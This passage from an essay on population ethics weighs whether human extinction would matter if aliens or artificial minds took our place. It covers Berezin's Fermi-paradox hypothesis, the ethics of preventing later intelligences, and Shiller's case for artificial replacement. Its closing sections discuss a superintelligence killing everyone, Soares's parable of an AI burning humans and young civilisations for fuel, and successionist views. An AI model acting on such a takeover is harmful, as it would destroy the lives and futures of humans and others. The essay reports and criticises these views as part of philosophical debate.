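We can't easily tell whether humans are kinder than the average spacefaring species, because we have a sample of one. We have extended our concern from tribes to nations, and partly to other animals, but we have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and we seem unusually prone to planned aggression for primates. If concern for strangers comes mainly from the advantages of cooperation, other civilisations may have as much of it as we do. If it comes from accidents of our cultural history, they may have much less, and our own descendants may too.

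Much also depends on the nature of morality. If any intelligent species could discover moral truths, as with mathematical ones, aliens might reach the same conclusions as we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that several people who read an early draft expected their considered values not to depend on anything specifically human. If values instead depend on who holds them, we have more reason to favour our own kind. Suppose we think there is an 80 per cent chance that others would create as much value as us and a 20 per cent chance that they would create none. Then r is 0.8 on average, which favours humans, though not by much. r would also fall if some spacefaring species had no conscious experiences.

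Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that our descendants might help beings who already exist elsewhere. They offer what they call wild guesses, made from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and other bad things:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about.
- If it is, our descendants will spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad there.
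- They will spend forty times as much on goals we would share as on goals opposed to ours.

On these guesses, our descendants would remove about twice as much harm as they created. But the result depends on the forty-to-one ratio. At about twenty to one, they would remove only as much harm as they created, and at ten to one they would create more than twice as much as they removed. People who set out to help can also do harm. A civilisation that filled other planets with wildlife, thinking it was doing them a favour, might multiply suffering enormously.

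### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, brings these questions together. The hypothesis is that it makes little difference to the value of the universe whether humanity ever creates a spacefaring civilisation. It combines two claims:

- **Civ-Saturation:** other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that ours would have used.
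- **Civ-Similarity:** they would create about as much value with those resources as we would.

In the formula, the first claim means that q × s is close to 1, and the second means that r is close to 1. The hypothesis holds only if both are true. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, from the same series, gives a best estimate that others would recover at least 84 per cent of our resources. If they used those resources 90 per cent as well as we would, about 76 per cent of the value of our future would survive our extinction.

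The 84 per cent figure depends on a controversial assumption about how to make decisions. In a large enough universe, there may be exact copies of us on distant planets, facing the same choices. Under *evidential decision theory*, we should choose the act that we would most like to learn we had chosen. Our copies will choose whatever we choose, so learning that we had decided to prevent extinction would also tell us that they had. Under *causal decision theory*, we should consider only what our own act causes.

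An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely:

| | Empty universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations exactly like ours | 1 | 50 |
| Resources each would gain by surviving | 100 | 10 |
| Resources lost for good if one dies out | 100 | 1 |

If we count only our own civilisation, the empty universe dominates the calculation because we would gain much more there. On average, 101 of the 110 units we could gain would be lost for good if we died out, so others would recover only 8 per cent. If we count our copies too, the crowded universe contributes 500 units, of which only 50 would be lost. Others would then recover 450 of the 600 units in total, or 75 per cent. The estimates in Riché's series follow the same pattern. Without the copies, the saturation claim is mostly false.

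Many philosophers would therefore reject the 84 per cent figure regardless of the astronomical evidence. Someone deciding whether to fund a vaccine may find it strange that the decision should depend on what copies of them are doing in unreachable galaxies. Supporters of evidential decision theory reply that we cannot choose differently from exact copies of ourselves, so it would be a mistake to choose as if only we were choosing.

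*The Convergent Path to the Stars* supports the similarity claim by pointing out that the civilisations that matter most here, those that settle a lot of space, are not a random selection of intelligent species. They have to win a series of races. The fastest kind of biochemistry gets a head start, as do the most suitable planets. One species then dominates its planet, and some regions, countries and companies pull ahead of others. The few individuals who shape the civilisation's move into space have won all these contests, so their values may vary much less than people imagine when they think of aliens.

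The essay also relies on a *mediocrity principle*, which holds that if we know nothing that distinguishes our civilisation from others, we should expect them to create similar value. We know very little about how a species' character today affects what its descendants will do in a billion years. The essay argues that we should stay close to the assumption that humans are typical unless we have strong evidence that they are unusual.

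The essay does not aim to review the opposing arguments. One difficulty is that the races select for the ability to expand, and a civilisation can be very good at expanding whether it treats weaker creatures as friends or as livestock. Even if we expect two unknown civilisations to be equally good on average, one may turn out wonderful and the other monstrous, so our ignorance doesn't remove the stakes. We can also act now to make our own descendants kinder, but we have no influence over what happens a billion light-years away.

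Riché concludes that if the hypothesis is largely true, people who want to benefit the distant future should care less about whether humanity survives and relatively more about what it does if it survives. They should then worry especially about machines with bad goals spreading out from Earth, since those machines could take resources that better civilisations would have used.

That would be a large change of emphasis, but extinction would still matter, even to someone who cared only about the distant future. When a reader suggested that the argument reduces the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, Riché agreed. If preventing extinction had been a thousand times as important as anything else we could do, a tenfold reduction would leave it a hundred times as important. If it had been only twice as important, something else would now come first.

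## Whether an early intelligence may prevent later ones

If other civilisations would use most of the space that our descendants left empty, our descendants could fill it only by taking it from them. Some of those civilisations may already exist, and others will never arise if our descendants settle the space first.

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, tries to explain why we see no sign of aliens, given how long they have had to appear and spread. He suggests that the first life to travel between the stars destroys all its rivals simply by growing. An expanding civilisation might do this without meaning to, as a construction crew might flatten an anthill. Even if its members tried to avoid harm, the machines they sent ahead, which would copy themselves from any material they found, would probably cause it. At close to the speed of light, these machines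 could cover the galaxy in about 100,000 years. Intelligent life took 3.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, so slower rivals would have almost no chance. Since nobody has destroyed us, we are probably the first. Berezin considers this future worse than extinction and hopes the hypothesis is wrong.

### Killing, leaving less and preventing

Suppose Berezin's settlers reach three planets. On the first, people farm, trade and bury their dead, and the settlers kill them by having machines take the planet apart for its metal. The second has clever animals whose descendants will build cities whatever the settlers do, but the machines carry off most of the metal the city-builders would have needed, so the settlers leave these later minds with less. The third is the only planet where the settlers prevent a later intelligence. It has only microbes, and intelligent life would evolve there in a billion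 years if nobody disturbed them, but the settlers cover the planet with their own cities and it never does.

The farmers have a clear complaint. The city-builders can complain of being poor, but they may find it hard to say that they are worse off than they would have been, because taking the metal probably changed which animals mated, and so who was later born. On the microbes' planet, no one who could complain ever comes to exist.

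A planet close to producing intelligence probably has many animals, so preventing a new intelligent species would usually mean killing them. If those animals can suffer, settlers have a strong reason to leave them alone, whatever their descendants might have become. A planet with only microbes is therefore a better test of whether prevention is wrong in itself. Refusing to build an artificial mind would also be prevention, but it would not interrupt anything that was going to happen without us.

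Not noticing life on a planet is a poor excuse for killing it. A crew that demolishes a house without checking for people inside is reckless even if the house is empty, and anyone who can cross interstellar space can check a planet for life before dismantling it. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, adds that settlement permanently ends a world's billions of years of isolation, so we should learn what we can from it first. But studying a planet's microbes, however closely, will not reveal the intelligent beings that might later evolve there, because they do not exist yet.

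In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1975; not the Hare of *Voices from another world*) doubts that leaving later beings with less can be so different from preventing their existence. He finds it strange to say that we would do badly by the next generation if we behaved badly enough to halve its size, but not if we behaved so much worse that there was no next generation. Similarly, it seems odd that settlers who take half the metal wrong the city-builders, while settlers who take it all, so that the city-builders never evolve, wrong nobody. One answer is that members of the smaller generation can complain only about what they themselves lack, not about their generation's size, and if there is no next generation, nobody lacks anything.

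### Could the first civilisation hold back?

Berezin took a side in an older dispute. In 1981 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would build self-copying probes that would explore the whole galaxy within about 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* Only one civilisation would have to decide to build them, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out. We see no probes, so Tipler concluded that there are no aliens.

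Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that, as Berezin reports it, any intelligent species would follow the same reasoning, limit its own growth, and try to destroy any other life that did not. According to an online post, *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, they also thought a cautious civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might turn the machines against their makers or remove the limits on their reproduction. Berezin thinks restraint is much harder than this suggests, because one exception is enough to ruin it and pressures such as market competition can lead a society to outcomes that none of its members wants.

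Berezin has not shown that intelligent societies inevitably spread. If none could stop itself, there would be little point in saying that it ought to. But the evidence is that we exist and see nobody else, which is also what we would expect if intelligent life were very rare or usually did not spread.

Sagan and Newman's cautious civilisations are willing to use force so that others can develop in peace, which raises a moral problem. Shooting down unoccupied probes to protect a planet of microbes seems acceptable, but killing the people who launched them is much harder to justify, because those people already exist and the intelligent beings who would benefit might never exist.

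### An argument against prevention

The case for sparing the microbes' planet can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. If we leave the planet alone, beings with good lives will eventually live there.
2. If we settle it, they never will, and our settling it is the reason.
3. Stopping good lives from coming about makes the world worse, or wrongs those who would have lived them.
4. Nothing gained by settling the planet outweighs this.
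5. So we should leave the planet alone.

People who accept Carter's hard steps will doubt the first premise, because on his view microbes hardly ever evolve into intelligent beings. Others will doubt that the later lives would be good. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists several writers, among them Torres, Brian Tomasik and Daniel Deudney, who fear that settling space could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Torres expects our descendants to divide into many species with different religions and politics, living in constant fear of one another and often at war.

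This is a reason for humans not to colonize space. But if any intelligent species spreading among the stars would pose the same danger, it is equally a reason to stop other species from doing so. Someone who accepts this argument might even welcome machines that prevented new spacefaring species from arising. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that the wars are unlikely. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances to reach well-prepared defenders, and anyone who wanted more resources could take them from billions of undefended stars.

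The reply to Torres also casts doubt on the second premise. If we are the first intelligent species in the galaxy and decide not to settle it, the second or the 275th may do so instead, and the microbes would then lose their planet anyway. "Someone else would have done it" is no defence for a murderer, who still wronged the victim. It is a much better defence for preventing later intelligences if our only reason against doing so is the impersonal one of making the world better, because we would then have no reason to hold back when that would not make the world better. We could still try to guard the planet, as Sagan and Newman's civilisations might.

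Many people will reject the third premise because they count only actual people. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes this view as almost self-evident to many but very hard to defend coherently. R. M. Hare objects that, on this view, preventing someone's existence makes it impossible for that very act to be wrong, which seems to him "too easy a way of avoiding crime". But some wrongs can be avoided in just this way. For example, someone who never makes a promise can never break one, and nobody thinks this is a way of escaping blame.

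The theories of earlier sections divide over the third and fourth premises as follows:

| View | Does stopping good later lives count against settling? | Could the lives of the settlers' descendants outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes |
| Critical-level view | Yes, if those lives would be above the critical level | Yes, if theirs are above it too |
| Average view | Yes, if those lives would be above the average | Yes, if theirs raise the average more |
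| McMahan | Yes, for the sake of those who would have lived | Yes |
| Principle of neutrality | No | There is nothing to outweigh |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | No, because they never exist to object | There is nothing to outweigh |

Views that accept the third premise are often hard to reconcile with the fourth, because if the natives' good lives count, so do those of the settlers' descendants. Suppose the planet will be habitable for another two billion years and can support ten billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. If we settle it now, 2 × 10¹⁷ people will live there. If we leave it alone and intelligent natives appear halfway through, there will be only 10¹⁷ of them. On the total view, we should leave the planet to them only if their lives would be more than twice as good as our descendants' lives. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will evolve,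 their lives would have to be more than twenty times as good.

The settlers could perhaps go somewhere else. Baum cites an estimate that implies billions or tens of billions of potentially habitable planets in the galaxy. While the settlers have more planets than they can populate, they lose little by passing over one. But the spare room would not last if their population kept growing. Berezin cites a calculation by Isaac Asimov that if humans kept multiplying at the rate of his day, they would need the whole observable universe within 4,200 years. Because they could not travel faster than light, they would run out of reachable planets even sooner.

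Baum defends consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences, and values only how lives feel to those who live them. The test for settling a planet is whether the result would be better than "whatever would otherwise exist" there. Baum applies this test mainly to planets that are lifeless or have life now, and concludes that settlement usually passes unless it harms the colonists, or harms native life more than it helps the colonists. Taken literally, the test also covers natives who would have evolved later.

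The same reasoning could require far more than leaving a planet alone. Baum imagines that we meet aliens capable of much greater happiness than ours. Humanity might then have a reason to destroy itself to give them more room. If the aliens instead valued flourishing ecosystems and decided that humans were better at looking after ecosystems, they would have a reason to destroy themselves for us, and each civilisation might try to destroy itself before the other did. Baum admits that this may sound absurd but sees it as a case of sacrifice for the greater good. Many readers will instead conclude that there is something wrong with a theory that treats people as containers for happiness.

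The four premises are most convincing when nobody takes the place of the natives who are prevented from existing. Berezin imagines a rogue artificial intelligence that fills a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself and turns every solar system into a supercomputer. If those computers felt nothing, no new lives would offset the ones they prevented, and on the total view the loss would be immense. On the principle of neutrality, this would still be no worse than if the natives had existed, unless the machines also harmed someone or destroyed something else of value.

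### If someone had prevented us

The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs made room for mammals. If some dinosaurs had built rockets and pushed it aside, probably nothing like us would ever have existed. The same might be true if a band of early apes had foreseen what their cousins would become and driven off every group that began to walk upright. We are glad that neither happened. It seems hypocritical to benefit from the room others left us and then leave none for later intelligences.

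A principle in R. M. Hare's paper would support this reversal. The Golden Rule tells us to do to others as we wish them to do to us. Hare extends the rule to cover the past, so that if we are glad people once treated us in a certain way, we should treat others that way too. He sees no morally relevant difference between wishing people to do something, wishing they had done it, and being glad they did. Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancies that led to our births, so, other things equal, we should not end a pregnancy that would lead to a life like ours. By the same reasoning, if we are glad that nobody kept our ancestors from evolving, we should not keep another intelligent species from evolving.

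Strange Matters' essay *Consider the Dinosaur* suggests one reply, that we can be glad of a result without approving of its cause. The writer is thankful that humans had their chance, but thinks a world in which the asteroid missed would have been worth having, even without us. The writer also would not exist without the brutal colonisation of the Americas, and believes the world would have been better without it. Dinosaurs that could build rockets would surely have been right to save themselves.

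That reply shows that our existence did not justify every sacrifice, but not that preventing it would have been no loss. R. M. Hare can agree that the dinosaurs were right, because his rule applies only when other things are equal. A herd of animals facing death by fire has a great deal at stake, while the settlers on the microbes' planet may have much less.

A more damaging reply is that we are often grateful for things nobody owed us. A woman whose life was saved by a stranger's kidney is grateful, but it does not follow that the stranger had a duty to give it, or that she must now give a kidney to someone else. John Harris, a critic of R. M. Hare, goes further and denies that never existing would have been worse for us. Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, quotes this reply and accepts part of each side. He thinks Hare's reasoning works when the same number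 of people will exist whatever we choose and we are only deciding how well off they will be, but fails when we are deciding whether anyone will exist at all.

If Giubilini is right, the reversal argument has some force when settlers would replace one population with another of about the same size. The settlers would then have to ask which population would live better. But the two populations will hardly ever be that close in size. Gottlieb observes that settling space changes both who will exist and how many.

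The argument also depends on whom we ask, because only those who came to exist can be glad that they did. The palaeontologist Dale Russell once proposed that, without the asteroid, dinosaurs might have evolved into a large-brained "dinosauroid". If they had, dinosauroid philosophers might be arguing today that they should let others come to exist, as the asteroid let them by missing, and none of them would mourn the humans who never existed. Whatever happens, those who exist as a result can be glad of it. If we die out and a raccoon civilisation follows, its members will be glad that we made way, just as our descendants will be glad if we survive.

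R. M. Hare suggests that we handle such conflicts by imagining that we must live as everyone affected in turn, including those who never get a life because of our choice, and choosing what we would then want. In pregnancy, he thinks this usually favours the child already on the way, since it has about an 80 per cent chance of being born and a later child in its place is much less certain. On the microbes' planet, the procedure would usually favour the settlers' children, who are nearly certain to exist if the settlers want them. The reversal argument therefore does not settle the matter by itself, and we still have to compare the two sides, as in the fourth premise.

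The argument also proves more than most people who use it want. R. M. Hare is glad not only that nobody aborted him but also that his parents conceived him, so he accepts a general duty to have children, limited by the burdens extra people place on others. A civilisation that followed his rule would have to seed barren planets as well as spare promising ones. Tooley's symmetry principle also makes stopping a process no worse than not starting it, but Tooley concluded that both are often permissible, while Hare concludes that both are wrong unless there is a good enough reason. Discussing Tooley's kitten, Hare says that if he learned he had grown from a kitten embryo, he would be just as glad that nobody had killed it.

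Humans have cut down the forests of the other great apes and hunted them. If their early ancestors had stopped ours, there would probably be many more of these apes today, so those ancestors would have been defending their own kind. If it would have been wrong of them to stop us, it would have been wrong despite the danger we posed. If it would have been justified, then we too may sometimes prevent a later intelligence that is likely to treat us as we have treated the apes.

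### Reasons to leave room that do not count lives

Someone who rejects the third premise could still think it greedy to take everything. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, doubts that humans could defend an exclusive claim even to the Moon if anyone else had a vital interest in it. The Moon's closeness and its effect on our daily lives may give us good grounds to object if others meddle with it, but not to claim that we alone own it. Our claim to a planet a thousand light-years away must be even weaker.

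Fairness is a good objection to leaving later intelligences fewer resources. If the city-builders are going to exist, the settlers should not take nearly all their metal. Fairness is harder to apply to preventing later intelligences from existing, because if the city-builders never evolve, nobody has received too small a share. Settlers who cared only about fairness could therefore avoid the objection by taking so much that the city-builders never evolved.

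We might avoid this result by setting some planets aside for later intelligences before we know whether any will arise. We need not give up much to do this. If the galaxy has ten billion habitable planets, a rule that reserved one in ten would protect a billion. Settlers also wouldn't have to guess which microbes might evolve into intelligent life. However, any particular fraction would be hard to justify, and harder to enforce over millions of years.

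Milligan accepts that we have a duty to extend human life by spreading to other worlds, but denies that this duty overrides every other. If preserving the species overrode everything else, it would also override the interests of the individual humans who make up the species. Milligan suggests that our long neglect of non-human beings is a further reason not to put human interests first in every conflict.

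A different reason not to prevent later intelligences is impersonal, and so doesn't depend on anyone having a claim to exist. A universe with many kinds of civilisation might be better than one with a single kind. But settlers would not necessarily make the universe more uniform. Torres's critic expects our descendants to become extremely varied, and values this variety as a product of freedom. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, hopes for many distinct, flourishing worlds modelled on the Earth, with billions of other planets left as they are. Owe would put life from Earth ahead of alien nature when the two conflict.

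These worlds would all still descend from one origin. Someone who loves languages might rather keep Basque than gain twenty dialects of Spanish. Similarly, a civilisation that began separately might differ from ours in ways that none of our descendants would. This is a reason to leave some planets alone, but not all of them, because the thousandth separate civilisation would probably add less variety than the second.

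Debates on *terraforming*, which means making another planet fit for life from Earth, have produced another reason for restraint. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that we should preserve natural formations that have an integrity of their own, even if nothing lives there. Martyn Fogg replied that humans are part of nature too, so there is no original state that we are bound to protect. Charles Cockell's view, as Baum summarises it, is more moderate. If native microbes matter in themselves, we may settle their planet as long as we do not harm them, and we should help them if we can, for example by bringing nutrients.

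Gottlieb denies that microbes have any welfare, assuming they are not conscious. He thinks their scientific value gives us some reason to leave them undisturbed, but that the value of settlements in protecting humanity from extinction outweighs it.

None of these writers is mainly concerned with minds that might one day evolve from microbes. A rule that protects microbes for their own sake would protect those minds only incidentally. It would apply just as strongly to a planet whose microbes would never evolve into anything else, and would give no protection to a sterile planet on which life was about to begin. Cockell's nutrients might even change which species evolved, so someone who wants alien life to follow its own course would have to object to helping microbes as well as harming them.

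In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, Mautner reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Rolston. He values the pattern that all cells on Earth share, in which genes code for proteins that help copy the genes. He argues that living things behave as if their purpose were to survive and spread, and that since we are living things, our purpose is to protect life and spread it as widely as possible. He proposes sending microbes to a few hundred new solar systems, which would leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched. Some of the microbes' descendants might eventually found civilisations.

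He accepts the risk to alien life because probes might take millions of years to find out whether other stars have life, and our own family of life will certainly end if it never leaves the solar system. To reduce the risk, he would aim the microbes at young systems where life has probably not started. If they did meet native life, the two might merge, and he thinks life would benefit either way.

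Seeding young planetary systems makes us less likely to kill existing life, but it does nothing to avoid preventing later life. On a planet where life has not yet begun, the newcomers could use up the ingredients and keep native life from ever starting. Claudius Gros's Project Genesis, which Universe Today describes, tries to avoid this by seeding only planets that could support life but would not otherwise develop any. If we could identify such planets, seeding them would not prevent any native intelligence from evolving. It might still create billions of years of animal suffering, which Mautner's ethics hardly addresses, since it emphasizes quantities of living matter.

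Mautner's main premise is also doubtful. Mosquitoes behave as if their purpose were to make more mosquitoes, but that gives neither mosquitoes nor anyone else a reason to want more of them. Even if we should want life to spread, it does not follow that it should be life of our kind. His ethics puts our family of life first, so it offers very little protection to later minds from elsewhere.

### Staying alive on Earth

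If preventing a later civilisation can be wrong, we may be doing it already, even without expanding into space. By living on Earth, we occupy the place where the descendants of raccoons might otherwise develop a civilisation.

Dinosaurs once hindered the evolution that led to us. According to the Strange Matters essay, dinosaurs and mammals lived side by side for 135 million years between mass extinctions, and no mammal grew larger than a badger in that time. Nobody thinks the dinosaurs wronged us by failing to die out sooner. Unlike them, we can know that our survival might prevent later intelligences, but that knowledge alone does not make it wrong to stay alive. A widow who stays in her lifelong home keeps out every family that might have moved in, and she does nothing wrong, even if one of those families would have been happier there than she is.

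Making way would also require a far greater sacrifice than passing over a planet. If anyone had to die, the claims of living people would outweigh the case for it on almost any view, except perhaps a consequentialism as strict as the one behind Baum's race to self-destruction. It could happen without killing if everyone stopped having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement recommends, though for the sake of the biosphere rather than a later civilisation. Baum objects that if life elsewhere counts too, our disappearance would remove the only species able to carry ecosystems from Earth to other worlds.

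The total view would rarely support making way for the raccoons either. We would be giving up an existing civilisation for one that might appear in fifty million years but probably would not. The exchange would be worthwhile only if our own future looked bad, or if we had strong evidence that the newcomers would do far better. People who accept the principle of neutrality would not count the newcomers' good lives as a reason to make the exchange.

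We can still be at fault for how we live on Earth. The Strange Matters essay mentions that some biologists think humans should share up to half of the Earth with wild creatures. The main reason is the animals alive now, but a planet with large forests and many wild species would also preserve more lineages from which a new intelligence might someday evolve. Humans could survive for a very long time on the other half.

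The case would be different if another species began to make fire or use language while we were still here. Its members would already exist, so holding them back would not be preventing minds from existing. Likewise, if our ancestors drove other intelligent humans to extinction, as Mills and colleagues think possible, they killed or displaced people who were already alive. Someone who thinks it permissible to fill the galaxy without considering the minds we prevent can still regard that as a grave wrong.

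## Whether humans should create or make way for artificial successors

Conscious machines could live alongside us, unlike a new species that evolved on Earth after us. We could prevent them simply by not building them, and if we made way for them, we would do so deliberately.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, thinks we should make way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

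1. We will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty, and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if we used them to support these artificial beings.
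4. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. So once we can build such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted and defends the fourth, starting from a claim most people accept. We should not improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller sees no good way to accept this, perhaps because of climate change, and still deny that we have a duty to make the future wonderful. The usual difference between harming people and failing to help them disappears when each policy produces different people. We can then only compare how well each population would live, and a duty to avoid the worse outcome looks just like a duty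 to choose the better one.

On Pummer's view, people can complain about suffering but not about missing out on happiness. Even with this distinction, Pummer's principles would apparently count against having a human child if we could instead create an artificial child with all the happiness and none of the suffering, unless something else justified having the human child, such as the parents' wish for a child of their own kind.

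Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of human ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last, though anyone who wanted human children could still have them. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would fall to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. The last humans would have their artificial children for company, which partly answers Finneron-Burns's worry about people growing old with nobody to look after them. Shiller argues that ending this way would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't claim that we have an obligation to do it.

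One objection is that struggle and imperfection give our lives depth. Shiller replies that we could build imperfections into artificial lives too, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of misery. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects designing a good life from scratch to be easier than repairing human bodies, which weren't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would also still need land to grow food.

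### Which possible minds the argument counts

Suppose we must choose one of these populations for the next century:

| Population | Number | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 5 |
| Artificial minds that live better | 10 billion | 8 |
| Artificial minds that live as well as humans but need fewer resources | 50 billion | 5 |

None of these beings exists yet, and those we don't choose never will. Narrow person-affecting views allow us to choose the humans, because the artificial minds would then never exist to be wronged. Shiller acknowledges that someone could reject the argument by holding that we owe future generations little, but calls this an extreme view with few adherents. Narrow views have more defenders than this description suggests.

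Wide views imply that if we are going to create one of the first two populations, it should be the artificial one. The philosopher Julian Savulescu similarly argues that parents should choose the child, of those they could have, who is likely to have the best life. His principle applies only to people who are having a child anyway. Likewise, a wide view could favour artificial heirs over human ones without giving us any reason to have heirs.

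The third population is better than the second on the total view, because its total welfare is 250 billion rather than 80 billion. But someone who accepts the principle of neutrality has no reason to prefer it even to the humans, since the extra 40 billion lives do not make the outcome better. Shiller's argument therefore requires much weaker assumptions if it relies on artificial lives being better than if it relies on there being more of them.

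Humans and artificial minds could also coexist. In reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller allows that we might keep a few small human communities. The argument supports a small human population much better than it supports extinction. Ten million humans would need about a thousandth of the resources of ten billion, so eliminating the last ten million would free very little for anyone else. Yet losing them would be the greatest loss for someone like Frick, who wants humanity to last but not necessarily to be as numerous as possible.

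### Artificial heirs as insurance

In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça argued that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to create silicon-based heirs, who could preserve some of what is valuable about us, than to do nothing. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Vilaça stresses that he and Lavazza were not recommending human extinction or replacement.

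Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, wonders whether the effort of creating successors as insurance against extinction would be better spent on preventing it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and a certain budget could either reduce it to 9 per cent or give us a 20 per cent chance of leaving successors whose future would be worth half as much as ours. Reducing the risk gains 1 per cent of the value of our future. The insurance gains the same, because 10 per cent of 20 per cent of a half is also 1 per cent. But prevention might also save eight billion living people, so the insurance would have to be considerably cheaper to be the better choice. Erler still accepts that ignoring the worst case altogether could be irresponsible.

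Artificial heirs are least reliable as insurance against human extinction if the threat is itself an artificial intelligence, which might compete for the computers the heirs would run on. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs might already be in place and able to fight back. Erler replies that a friendly network powerful enough to do that could probably have saved the humans too.

Lavazza and Vilaça also allow that the heirs might not be conscious. Such heirs might even continue our minds in a sense, if they had our memories, beliefs and aims. Erler finds this possible but doubts it would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we became superb pianists. Those who think preferences matter without consciousness may disagree, but Erler concludes that the case for artificial heirs is much stronger if they are conscious.

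As of 2026, there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in a machine. A machine's reports of its feelings are weak evidence, since it may have learned to talk that way from human writing. Shiller argues that if artificial parts did everything neurons do, the result would act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to believe it also had experiences like ours. This argument is more persuasive for a close copy of a brain than for a machine that produces similar behaviour in some other way. Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious, but warns that this doubt is a precarious reason for rejecting replacement. Someone who relies on it may have to reconsider if scientists learn more about minds.

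### If a superintelligence killed everyone

In 2025 Torres asked how equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views would judge our extinction if a superintelligence caused it. Torres does not think this likely, and mainly considers a machine with no moral value of its own. The verdicts depend on how the machine goes about it:

| View | It kills everyone violently | It honestly persuades everyone to have no children |
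|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and worse still because of everything that will never follow | Still a great loss |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | The killing is very bad, but the world afterwards is better | Good |

If the machine killed everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether this was bad, because some philosophers deny that death can harm the person who dies. Torres thinks that if people knew what was coming, their despair could be worse than in any other disaster, since nobody could comfort them by saying that it wasn't the end of the world.

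Pro-extinctionists would judge our replacement by machines differently if the machines were conscious. Benatar's argument applies to all conscious life, so anyone who accepts it has no reason to welcome human extinction if we leave behind a galaxy full of machines that can suffer.

Vilaça makes three main criticisms. First, he argues that Torres did not review enough of the literature to claim that bioethicists have not examined the subject adequately and that philosophers lack a robust framework for it. He reports that two searches for academic work on superintelligence and theoretical frameworks returned 259 and 174 results. Second, he thinks that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, which may leave people less worried about dangers supported by better evidence. Third, he objects that Torres linked Vilaça's work with Lavazza to "digital eugenics", although Vilaça and Lavazza never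 proposed to do away with biology.

The last complaint seems fair, given what Lavazza and Vilaça proposed. The others do little to weaken the table, because a search count does not measure the quality of the existing work, and the verdicts of the three views do not depend on how probable the event is.

### Would an AI civilisation make up for the loss?

Matthew Barnett argues that if AI killed everyone, it would be a devastating tragedy but not an astronomical one, because an AI civilisation could carry on and spread through the galaxy. This is a reply to the usual argument that extinction would be astronomically bad because it would destroy the whole future of civilisation. Barnett does not want anyone to be forcibly replaced. But he thinks faster AI progress could save many lives through medicine, and that a tiny reduction in extinction risk would not justify giving up those lives.

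If an AI killed us and then spread, *q* and *s* in the earlier formula for the value lost through our extinction would be close to 1. The loss would then depend almost entirely on *r*, the value the AI would create with the same resources, relative to what we would create. If the AI is equally likely to create nothing of value or 40 per cent as much as we would, *r* averages 0.2, and our extinction would still lose about 80 per cent of the value of our future. Barnett can reply that *r* might just as well be above 1, as Shiller would expect.

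In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect a future controlled by a hastily built superintelligence to have close to zero value. They doubt that such a machine would be conscious in the way that matters, and they think that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every human and every young alien civilisation within reach for fuel, then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. Such an AI would destroy the futures of other civilisations as well as our own.

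In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson is more hopeful. He thinks AIs are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture. But our culture includes cruelty as well as kindness, and a machine might learn to describe both perfectly without caring about either. Nobody has seen what a civilisation of machines would do if left to itself, so a confident estimate of *r*, high or low, is hard to defend.

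Barnett also criticises people who would pause AI even if billions died early because medicine advanced more slowly. He thinks they care more about humans who may never exist than about people alive today, and that an impartial utilitarian would count the AI civilisation too. Some supporters of a pause may be partial to humans, but others may be impartial and expect *r* to be low. Yudkowsky and Soares see no real conflict between protecting living people and protecting the distant future, because they think backing off does both. If they are right about the danger, that holds for a thirty-year-old, but it is harder to defend for an eighty-year-old who will die before anyone builds an AI that might have cured them.

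### People who welcome a handover

Journalists often use the word *successionists* for people who think AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, though these people do not all want the same thing.

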